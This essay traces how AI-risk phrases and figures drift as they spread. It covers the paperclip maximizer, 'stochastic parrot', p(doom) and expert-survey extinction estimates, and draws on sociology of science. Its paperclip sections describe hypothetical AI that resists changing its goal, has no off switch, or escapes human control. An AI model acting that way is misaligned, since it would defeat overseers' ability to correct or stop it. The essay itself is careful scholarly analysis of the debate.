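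Hilgartner examined an estimate by the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto of the share of American cancer deaths that might be due to diet. They put it at 35% but thought anything from 10% to 70% was defensible. Scientists as well as journalists later quoted the 35% without the range. Even scientists from neighbouring fields are an audience for popularization, as *The Multiple Publics of Science* also argues.

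Scientists are mostly the ones who decide when a simplification counts as a distortion, and Hilgartner thought that they do so when it suits them. They simplify freely to win funding or to persuade people to follow health advice, but they can accuse outsiders of distorting science "even if they accurately repeat statements made to them by scientists". The same could happen in the AI debate. A researcher might tell a committee that advanced AI will resist being switched off, and the researcher's colleagues might complain about media hype when a reporter prints the sentence. Or a critic of the industry might call language models autocomplete in an interview, and later complain that people think they only finish sentences.

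Hilgartner's argument doesn't show that distortion is merely a word for simplifications that experts dislike. Leaving out Doll and Peto's range is a simplification, possibly a bad one. Saying that they had shown diet to cause 70% of cancer deaths would be false, as anyone could see from their report, whether or not an expert had complained. His argument is a reason to compare a phrase with a particular text, and to apply the same test to scientists' own summaries.

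Researchers could test Hilgartner's claim about motives by writing pairs of sentences about AI, one alarming and one reassuring, that leave out the same number of conditions, and asking specialists which sentences are distortions. If he is right, worried specialists will mostly object to the reassuring sentences and sceptical specialists to the alarming ones. If both groups object to the same sentences, they are judging accuracy instead.

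### Making the unfamiliar familiar

Fleck explained how conditions disappear, but people also replace them. Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist, studied how psychoanalysis spread through French society in the 1950s, using questionnaires and a large collection of press articles. He called the result a *social representation*, a shared picture that lets a group talk about something new.

People make an unfamiliar technical idea familiar through two processes. In *anchoring*, they connect it to a category they already have. French Catholics, for instance, could compare a session with a psychoanalyst to confession. In *objectification*, they turn an abstract idea into something they can picture or point at. "Complexes" became things that a person has, like measles. Ordinary people kept a simple picture of a conscious and an unconscious mind, with repression between them producing complexes,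 but this picture largely left out libido, which was central to Freud's theory.

AI lends itself to both processes. People who anchor it to science fiction robots imagine a creature with red eyes that hates us. They leave out the role of the AI's goal, because film robots just want to live. People who anchor a chatbot to the word suggestions on their phone imagine a harmless gadget, and overlook the possibility that training to predict words might produce something that can plan. A parrot is another ready-made image of this kind.

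Moscovici also found that the communist, Catholic and mass-circulation press each handled psychoanalysis differently. The communist papers attacked it as an American import, while the Catholic ones accepted the parts that fitted Catholic teaching. We should likewise expect misunderstandings of AI to cluster by group. Moscovici's theory helps explain misunderstandings of instrumental convergence if nearly everyone in one group imagines malice and nearly everyone in another imagines little more than a predictive keyboard, but it helps little if a hundred people misunderstand the idea in a hundred unrelated ways.

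For decades, psychologists have criticized the theory as vague, with some justification. Almost any popular belief resembles something older, so a researcher who looks for the anchor after learning what people believe can almost always find one. In a fair test, researchers would first ask people what AI reminds them of, and only later which conclusions they accept.

### Words that work because they are loose

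People can work together well without a shared explanation, although all these accounts treat the lack of one as a gap, if an understandable one. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) studied a zoology museum at Berkeley that in the early twentieth century depended on professional biologists, amateur naturalists, trappers, a wealthy patron and university administrators. The director wanted evidence for a theory of evolution and the trappers wanted money, but they didn't need to agree about why a specimen mattered as long as the animal arrived intact with a correctly completed form.

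Star and Griesemer used the term *boundary objects* for things like the specimens, the forms and the map of California. Each was flexible enough for every group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise. A group could also define it more precisely for its own purposes, as the biologists did when they marked their map with life zones that meant nothing to the trappers.

People use "AI safety" to mean different things. To one researcher it means preventing human extinction, to a product manager it means stopping a chatbot from insulting customers, and to an official it may mean testing models for help with weapons. These people can attend the same conference and fund the same institute. Because they share no common definition, someone who uses the term but can't define it for all of them has not necessarily failed to learn anything.

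In a 2014 article, the philosopher and historian of science Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent described a looser kind of term, the buzzword. Her main example was "public engagement in science", which policymakers, companies and scientists had all adopted. Such phrases point to something everyone should care about and set an attractive goal, which brings people together in an unstable coalition. Public engagement is hard to oppose, and so is "responsible AI". This may also partly explain why governments have adopted "superintelligence" as a label.

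A follow-up question can help distinguish a boundary object from a buzzword. A boundary object has stricter local versions, so the biologist or the trapper can give a definite answer, while a buzzword may have no stricter version anywhere. "Alignment" passes this test among AI researchers, who can say what they mean by it even when they mean different things. The term "boundary object" had itself become something of a buzzword by 2010, when Star complained that scholars had begun to call anything with several meanings a boundary object and to forget about the forms and the shared work.

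A word's survival also doesn't show that its vagueness is useful. Many vague words fall out of use, and others may last only because nobody has bothered to replace them. To show that vagueness helps, someone would have to observe what happens when a committee fixes a definition. The vagueness was keeping the groups together only if at least one of them then opposes the definition or stops using the word.

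Using technical words loosely also causes problems. Two parties can vote for a law against "loss of control", each thinking the other means the same thing by the phrase, and not discover otherwise until a regulator tries to apply the law to a system that misbehaves but is easy to correct.

### The certainty trough

Vague terms let people agree without knowing much, but they don't explain why some of those people are so sure. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie of how engineers developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, offers an explanation. The people who worked on the systems knew how many assumptions went into a figure for a missile's accuracy, and had private doubts. Those who managed the programmes or relied on the missiles took the figures more or less at face value. The greatest doubts came from outsiders who distrusted the whole enterprise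 or backed a rival, such as the crewed bomber. They could point out that nobody had ever fired the missiles along their wartime route over the North Pole to Russia.

If we plot uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts high, dips in the middle and rises again. MacKenzie called the dip the *certainty trough*. The people in it are committed to the technology but don't produce the knowledge about it. They see the results without the arguments that went into them, and they have no motive to look for problems.

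More than one group in the AI debate is probably surer of technical results than the people who produced them. A campaigner who relies on shutdown experiments may be surer of what they show than the people who ran them, and a manager who has bought a chatbot may be surer that its safety features work than the engineers who built them. Critics who distrust the AI companies altogether are likely to doubt both the reassuring results and the frightening ones, because they think both help to sell the product.

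A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe anywhere between 5% and 60% may be very alarmed, but she isn't certain. MacKenzie's idea implies that people at a middle distance will give narrower ranges than she does, whether their numbers are high or low. To test this, we would have to ask people for ranges as well as single figures. We would also have to classify them by what they do rather than by how well they think they understand the subject, because people tend to think they can explain how things work until someone asks them to. Psychologists call this error the illusion of explanatory depth.

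MacKenzie offered the trough as a rough sketch, and it does not fit every field. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who studied climate modellers, argued in 2005 that people who build models can become too attached to them to see their faults, and that scientists who work with observations sometimes judge the models better. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, since most modellers use components that somebody else built. Both difficulties apply to AI. Staff at the leading companies work closely with the systems but also have careers and shares at stake. A researcher who tests a model through a public interface produces knowledge about a system she didn't build and cannot inspect from the inside.

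### Where the predictions differ

Most of these accounts can be true together. A lawmaker may borrow "superintelligence" from an expert, picture a robot when she says it, and find the word useful because her opponents use it too. But some of the accounts' predictions conflict. In Fleck's account, certainty keeps rising towards the edge of the outer circle, whereas in MacKenzie's it falls again among people who distrust the whole project. Putnam's account predicts that speakers will drop a mistaken use once a specialist corrects them, while Moscovici's predicts that they are likely to agree politely and still picture a robot.

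| Account | Who repeats phrases | How confident they are | Whether meaning drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of linguistic labour | Anyone with a use for the word | Open to correction by experts | Little if experts agree; it splits if they don't |
| Half-understood belief and the guru effect | People who trust the source | As confident as their trust is strong | The words stay put while interpretations vary |
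| Fleck's circles | Everyone outside the specialty, other scientists included | More confident at each step outwards | Conditions drop out along the way |
| Hilgartner on popularization | Scientists as well as journalists | As confident as suits the speaker's purpose | Yes, beginning inside science |
| Social representations | Groups that have to talk about something new | Confident, because the image is familiar | Yes, towards a different familiar category in each group |
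| Boundary objects and buzzwords | Groups that need one another's support | Sure that the topic matters, less sure what it covers | Several meanings last side by side |
| Certainty trough | Mainly people who rely on results they did not produce | Most confident at a middle distance | No clear prediction |

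## Two phrases traced from their origin: paperclip maximizer and stochastic parrot

Fleck and Moscovici both expected ideas to change as they spread, which we can check by comparing later versions with the first. "Paperclip maximizer" comes from people who fear advanced AI, and "stochastic parrot" from critics of the AI industry. Both have a known first text, and in both cases an author has since commented on what the phrase came to mean to other people.

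### The paperclips of 2003

The earliest known mention of the paperclip maximizer idea is in a message by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who is now the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. According to the forum thread *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, he sent it on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for technology optimists. He described hostile AIs with no attractive qualities except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our whole human morality.

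Bostrom used the same example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper for a conference that seems to have taken place that summer. Yudkowsky's message was therefore public earlier, but people usually write conference papers months ahead, so this doesn't settle who thought of the example first. The paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works, though not for the paperclips. Yudkowsky believes he used the example in an even earlier message, which nobody seems to have found.

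Bostrom mentions paperclips twice, first to show that a superintelligence need not have human motives. Its only goal might be to serve humanity, or to make as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he describes how well-meaning programmers could create the paperclip version if they "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". The machine would then turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

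Bostrom's paper differs from the story most people know. Nobody in it wants paperclips or owns a business that makes them, and Bostrom doesn't specify the programmers' mistake. He also concludes that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnology.

### Where the goal comes from

Bostrom warns that programmers may specify the wrong goal, which is a failure of outer alignment. Anyone who accepts this will want to specify goals more carefully.

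Yudkowsky later explained his own lesson as a problem of inner alignment, in which training produces a system with an arbitrary goal that nobody chose. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its users seem pleased. Like the robot that learns to find red doors instead of coffee, it may learn to pursue something else, such as a certain pattern of words. While it is weak, it gets that pattern by being helpful. If it became powerful enough to get the pattern in other ways, it would look for the one that used the fewest resources, and might end up endlessly repeating a tiny structure that means nothing to anybody. Specifying the developers' wishes more carefully would not help, because the system never adopted them as its goal. The developers would need a way to find out what goal it had learned.

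It is unclear whether Yudkowsky meant this in 2003, because the line on the mailing list leaves open how the AI got its goal. The remark about stupidity makes a different point, the orthogonality thesis, which is that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. On another occasion he said the original point was that a superintelligence might best satisfy its goal by creating a world we would find nearly worthless, which also leaves open where the goal came from.

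Yudkowsky's own reference entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the machine by a formula and doesn't mention training. The machine multiplies the number of paperclips by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe, and takes whichever action it expects to give the highest total. (A paperclip that lasts a hundred years counts for as much as a hundred that last one year each.) Yudkowsky uses this to explain why the machine would seek matter and energy, and why it would not change its own goal, since a machine with the goal of making staples would make fewer paperclips. In an exchange that the economist Caplan (2016) reproduced, Yudkowsky again used the example to explain instrumental convergence, saying that the machine does not hate people but can use their atoms.

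But Yudkowsky was already making the training argument in 2008, within five years of the first message, with a different example. He criticised a proposal to train an AI on happy human faces, warning that it might learn to value the look of a smile and end up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces", a phrase that the Alignment Forum quotes in its entry on the paperclips. Probably the paperclips originally stood for any worthless goal, however the machine acquired it, and he later tied them to the explanation he cared about most.

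### The paperclip factory

The example soon reached people outside the mailing lists. In July 2011 a forum user reported that the novelist who wrote *Robopocalypse*, about a robot uprising, had cited "Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario", according to a list of posts on GreaterWrong, which republishes the forum's pages. The example became more widely known through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, Bostrom himself put the AI in a factory, where it manages production and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

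Later retellings disagree about where the goal comes from. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), based on a conversation with Bostrom that August, describes people giving an AI an "explicit goal". In June 2016 The Economist ran a version, which survives as Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, in which the AI "decides to amass as many paperclips as possible". This version leaves out the programmers, so the machine seems to act on a whim. Yet it is closer to Yudkowsky's lesson than Salon's more careful wording is, because nobody asked for paperclips.

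*Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a retelling of the paperclip story on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, ends with "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race." A book review on the website Fourmilab blames a factory manager for failing to hire a philosopher to think through the goal he had programmed. The computer game *Universal Paperclips* came out in October 2017, and in it the player clicks to make paperclips until the process more or less runs itself. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* explained that philosophers had long discussed an "automated paperclip factory".

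The factory story is an example of what Moscovici called objectification, because it turns an abstract worry into a concrete scene with a building and an owner. Its familiar moral, that we should be careful what we wish for, is also in Bostrom's paper, so the journalists didn't invent it. But readers can easily object that nobody would give a superintelligence such a silly order. That objection is a reasonable response to the factory story, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's version, in which nobody gives the order. A commenter in the 2023 thread worried that people who rightly dismiss the factory story will wrongly conclude that there is nothing to fear.

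Another commenter raised the better objection that the paperclip machine has no goal of obeying people, not harming them or stopping when told to, so its inventor has in effect designed it without an off switch. This objection applies wherever the machine's goal came from, and it resembles Thorstad's point about systems with several goals. Yudkowsky replies to people who mock the single-minded machine that he chose one goal only to keep the explanation simple, and that a machine with a hundred goals would do the same. That is true if all hundred are like making paperclips, but it may not be if one is a strong wish to do what people ask. The two sides disagree about whether training can reliably produce such a wish.

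### From paperclips to squiggles

On 27 October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had misunderstood the paperclip example, and that the lesson they took from it was "false and not valuable". This alarmed a forum user called No77e, who started the thread *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* in January 2023 to ask what they had missed. No77e had met the example in Bostrom's book, in a popular introduction to AI risk and in a series of educational videos about a stamp-collecting machine, and had learned much the same lesson each time. Someone else asked why Yudkowsky had waited a decade to object.

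By April 2023, editors of the Alignment Forum's main entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, had renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer", after the tiny meaningless structures. Successive versions of the entry credited the idea first to Bostrom, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and finally to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. The editors also changed "The originally intended lesson was" to "Yudkowsky has since stated the originally intended lesson was". The second wording is better because there is a record of his later statement but not of his intention in 2003. The renamed entry still quotes Bostrom's sentence about turning the Earth into paperclip facilities.

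Some forum users object that Bostrom's version was never a misreading, since he published it in the same year and wrote plainly about a mistake by programmers. A machine that makes real paperclips is also a different idea from one that makes squiggles, so "squiggle maximizer" isn't just a new name for "paperclip maximizer". Nor does a phrase's origin determine what it means now. One user asked where anyone had argued that squiggles are more likely than paperclips or any other outcome.

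The objectors are right about the history. A journalist who describes programmers choosing a bad goal is repeating Bostrom fairly accurately, and distorts the idea only if the standard is what Yudkowsky now says he meant. The situation resembles those Hilgartner described, since an author is claiming the right to decide which simplifications count as errors. Yudkowsky's complaint is still useful as a warning that the popular version leaves out the problem he thinks is harder. Another forum user suggested that if people had explained the idea with many different examples instead of always using paperclips, readers could have compared them and worked out what they had in common.

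### The parrot paper

"Stochastic" means governed by chance. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru was then a leader of Google's ethical AI team. Another author appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, lists Margaret Mitchell and three further contributors. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru nine days before the conference accepted the paper, because she would not take her name off it. Google said she had resigned. The dispute was widely reported, and the paper was famous before it was published. The publicity probably helped a good deal to spread the phrase.

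The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and most of the text is about the problems that come with size. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one system emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They argue that huge collections of internet text over-represent the views of people with power, and that developers should collect only as much data as they can document. When the paper came out, UW News, the news site of Bender's university, began its account with racism and environmental damage.

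The parrot belongs to a further argument, about why fluent text misleads people. It goes roughly like this:

1. Language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings.
2. A language model learns only from forms, by predicting pieces of text from the text around them.
3. It therefore has no access to meaning, and its output does not rest on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader.
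4. People cannot help imagining a speaker behind the words they read, so they supply the meaning themselves.
5. They may then trust, or be hurt by, text for which nobody is responsible.

Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had defended the second and third steps in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and begins to answer in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful reply because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

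Bender and colleagues give a real case of the harm in the last step. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" on Facebook in Arabic, software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The man did mean something by his words, but the software lost that meaning, and the fluent translation gave no sign of the error.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines the parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". This stitching produces new sentences from old pieces. The paper discusses word-for-word repetition separately, as a privacy risk, because people can sometimes get a model to reveal personal details from its training data.

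### "They only copy"

The claim has since become shorter. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studies Senate hearings and argues that the industry shaped how senators understood the technology. In the background section, she writes that "rather than learning or understanding, AI models copy". She then cites "stochastic parrot" and adds that the models do not know or learn and "only predict", no matter how large they become.

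Three things have changed since 2021. First, stitching has become copying, although Leach also mentions patterns and probability. Second, a denial that models *understand* has become a denial that they *learn*, whereas Bender and colleagues found the question of what models learn about the structure of language interesting. Third, a claim about language models has become a claim about "AI". That last change fits badly with Bender's later work, which Leach quotes in the same section. Bender objects to the word "AI" as marketing, and complains that companies use the benefits of narrow, well-defined tools to justify trying to build "everything machines".

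In December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, applied the phrase to humans, posting "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender responded in a New York magazine profile that people who badly want to believe in intelligent machines end up lowering their idea of themselves to match. Yudkowsky thinks people missed his point, but Altman seems to have understood Bender's and rejected it. The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

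### Is the short claim true?

The claim that models "only copy" is false if taken literally. Models do sometimes repeat their training text, but they also write new sentences, as anyone can check by asking for a poem about someone they know. Leach takes a better version of the claim from another writer, that models produce apparently creative work only by drawing on what people have already made. That is a serious point about what companies owe writers and artists, but it would hold even if the models understood every word.

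"Only predict" is harder to judge. It fairly describes how developers begin training a language model, though they now usually go on to reward models for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. But "only" is questionable, because predicting something well may require a model of whatever produces it.

Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed colour, the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. The network had seen only forms, but it had built something that works like a model of a very small world. This is good evidence against treating the third step of the parrot argument as a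 general rule. However, a list of Othello moves determines the position completely, while ordinary text describes the world much less fully.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked inside one of the company's models while it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model had already activated the word "rabbit" before writing the second line, and when the researchers suppressed that word, it ended the line with "habit" instead. The model had selected a rhyme in advance and written the line to lead up to it, which is more than most people mean by "only predicts the next word". However, Anthropic sells the model, and its researchers reported that their method worked satisfactorily on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

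People who defend the phrase "stochastic parrot" can point to odd failures. Leach mentions that models still get some simple questions wrong. People do too, so what matters is the kind of mistake. In 2024 researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school maths problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, as if a number near the end of a problem had to be used. This looks a lot like pattern matching. But those models are now two years old, and one such mistake shows only that a model's understanding is unreliable.

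People who argue about these results often mean different things by "understand". If meaning requires an intention to communicate with somebody, as Bender and colleagues hold, then no discovery about board games will refute their argument, because it won't show that a model has that intention. But language models do have some understanding if the word means having an internal model that one can apply to new cases, and in that sense "only predict" is misleading.

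Whether an AI system understands language doesn't tell us whether it is dangerous. A chess program can win games without understanding anything in Bender's sense. The argument about the off switch assumes a machine that acts as if it had a goal, whether or not it understands what "off" means. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from an argument about misleading text and careless data collection. That argument doesn't address whether advanced AI is dangerous, so replying "it's just a stochastic parrot" doesn't settle the question.

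### What the wording cannot tell us

The wording of both phrases stayed the same, but the lessons drawn from them changed. Retellings of the paperclip story added a factory and an owner, while later uses of "stochastic parrot" dropped the original qualifications and applied the phrase to more kinds of machine. Comparing texts is a good way to find such changes, but it doesn't establish how common each version is, because a handful of retellings isn't a representative sample. It also reveals little about what any particular writer understood.

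The computer scientist Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, introduces the paperclip maximizer as a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI, then cheerfully argues that a world devoted to paperclips would be surprisingly rich. He may never have heard of Yudkowsky's version, or he may know it well and have chosen the one his readers would recognise, because the joke depends on their recognising it. Leach describes the parrot paper's arguments about bias and energy use, so she evidently knows more about it than its title, and "AI models copy" may be a deliberate simplification to get to her main subject sooner.

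Caplan is unusual because he admitted in writing that he didn't understand part of the argument. When Yudkowsky asked him which parts of the case for worrying about AI he denied, he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but said the rest of the orthogonality thesis was so "jargony" that he didn't know whether he agreed. If he had just written "agreed", readers couldn't have told that he hadn't understood the thesis.

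An interviewer could learn more about what a speaker means by asking one question about each phrase. For the paperclip maximizer, the interviewer could ask who chose the machine's goal. The popular answer is "the factory owner", Bostrom's is "the programmers, by mistake", and Yudkowsky's is "nobody". For the stochastic parrot, the interviewer could ask what a language model would have to do before the speaker stopped calling it one. Someone who knows only the slogan will probably name a task, which a model may already be able to do. Someone who knows the 2021 argument will answer that no performance with text alone would be enough, and should be able to explain why.

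## How probability estimates and the one-sentence extinction statement were repeated

People often repeat a probability estimate without saying what event it refers to. The number itself should be easier to repeat accurately than a story about paperclips, because anyone can check whether it has changed.

To agree or disagree with "there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe", you need to know what counts as a catastrophe, what period the estimate covers, what it assumes, and who made it. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of wiping us out in any given year should put the risk at just under 10% over the next ten years and about 52% by 2100. Someone who sees an even chance that anybody will build superintelligence, and a 40% chance that it will kill everyone if they do, can truthfully answer either 20% or 40%, depending on whether the question assumes that superintelligence is built. In *Views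 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted a well-known survey question and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They acknowledge that this may have raised the answers.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate specifies an outcome and a time frame, but not the conditions it depends on. The text of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports it correctly, but the summary at the top attributes to "AI safety researchers" a 10% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity this decade", a deadline about six years earlier than Hubinger's. The summary probably merges his estimate with a remark by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, that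 AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

Another 10% estimate refers to something much milder. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by late 2030 under business as usual. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An event that hurt nobody could therefore qualify on financial losses alone. IDM contrasts this with an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. The tournament's subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) gave estimates that differed roughly tenfold, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language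 models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

### Where p(doom) came from

Mathematicians write the probability of an event A as P(A). "P(doom)" seems to have begun as half-joking shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum Yudkowsky founded, where users like to attach probabilities to their beliefs. It isn't clear who used it first.

Specialists were already using the term "P(doom)" loosely before most journalists had heard of it. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys AI researchers, put the heading "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%" over some of its results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, although the survey questions had spelled out the outcome. The same people wrote both the careful wording and the short version, which fits Hilgartner's argument that experts simplify their own work too.

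The term reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains "doom" as a catch-all for engineered viruses, cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. Two people who both say 20% may therefore fear different things, and they may also mean different things by the number. According to Axios, people inside a lab can use a figure like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while other people interpret it as they would an aircraft's failure rate.

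### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known statistical claim in the debate is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which included three questions relevant to the claim. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded, some only in part.

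| What respondents gave a probability for | Median answer |
|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming that machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% |

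AI Impacts asked different random subsets of respondents the last two questions, and 149 people answered the first and 162 the second. The estimate was higher for extinction through losing control of AI, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be noise, or that people may find a specific story more likely than a general statement that includes it.

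*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) names two New York Times pieces from March 2023 among those that brought the experts' fears to the public. The columnist Ezra Klein quoted the question about control in full and gave its median answer, 10%. Twelve days later, the historian Yuval Noah Harari published an essay with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two critics of the technology industry. They began by asking readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after hearing from half of its engineers that it had a 10% chance of crashing. They then described a survey of over 700 academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, half of whom had put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more.

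The essay's sentence is a simplification that leaves out one important result. It keeps "or similar disempowerment", which many later versions drop, and a median of 10% does mean that at least half the answers were 10% or higher. But the essay relies on the question with the highest median and doesn't mention the nearly identical one, which had a median of 5%. Only 162 people answered the question it used, and AI Impacts had selected them for publishing at a conference, not for building the leading systems. In the essay's favour, 48% of respondents gave at least 10% to the vaguer "extremely bad" outcome, so "nearly half" would have been a fair report of that slightly different question.

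The aeroplane comparison is more misleading than the one-sentence extinction statement. Engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from tests and the records of thousands of earlier flights, but no such record exists for superintelligence. The comparison has still lasted, perhaps because it turns an abstract number into a familiar decision. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a guide for people lobbying legislators, shortens it to "If there's a 10% chance the airplane crashes, you don't fly."

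The same sheet has a reply for legislators who object that experts disagree. It says that experts disagree only about whether the risk is 10% or 50%, and that "Even the floor is 10%." This is false, because a quarter of survey respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero.

Some sceptics have also misread these surveys, concluding that most respondents skipped the extinction questions or that only a handful answered them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains that the software sends each question to a random subset of respondents so that the survey can cover more questions. In the 2023 edition, nearly everyone answered some version of the extinction question. A random 162 people can represent all the respondents, though less precisely than 738 would.

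Critics have a stronger case against the response rate, which was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk. She also found that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

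This is a strong defence against the charge of bias, but it also makes the number less informative. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this". If people who can't remember thinking about the subject give the same median as people who have read about it for years, knowledge of the arguments can't have had much influence on the 5% figure. Collins's astronomers also answered questions about gravitational waves without specialist knowledge, but the people marking their answers could tell that they lacked it.

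### Medians, means and the later surveys

In 2023 AI Impacts extended the survey to six conferences and journals, and 2,778 researchers took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Among the 1,321 who answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median probability estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

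The mean of about 16% is higher than the median of 5% because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Five answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, for example, have the same median and mean. The real answers were about as scattered, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%. So 5% isn't a consensus, and it's possible that hardly anyone believes the probability is 16%.

Several news reports left out the spread of answers. Gizmodo wrote that the survey "says there's a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which presents a median guess as a finding, omits disempowerment, and adds a loss of control that wasn't in the general question. IFLScience called the 5% a mean. AI Impacts, in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, had already warned against another misreading, that 5% of researchers expect disaster. A short report can avoid these errors, as TIME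 did by reporting in one sentence that a majority saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes".

Researchers answered the newest edition of the survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the general question. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. The claim in the 2023 essay was debatable when it appeared, but it now describes the evidence well.

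The median doubled, but the mean rose by only two percentage points, so the change is easy to overstate. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, already gave at least 10%. If that share rises just past half, the median jumps from 5% to 10% even though few people have changed their minds. The headline "Researchers' fear of extinction doubles" would describe the median accurately but mislead readers about how much researchers' views had changed.

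The 10% figure also doesn't imply any particular policy. In the same edition of the survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster than it does now, and another 34% if it developed more slowly. A speaker who quotes the 10% as proof that AI researchers want a slowdown is attributing to those researchers a conclusion they didn't reach.

### Amodei's 25%

On stage in Washington on 17 September 2025, the journalist Jim VandeHei asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei said "I really hate that term" and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

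Amodei did not specify an outcome, date or conditions for his 25% estimate. His two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a merely disappointing future, so the estimate sounds like a conversational answer rather than the result of a calculation. Others then supplied an outcome. A post on X about the exchange called it "disaster", and Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* listed what Amodei meant, from threats to "societal systems" to existential risks. Windows Central wrote of "A 25 percent chance of AI dooming us all".

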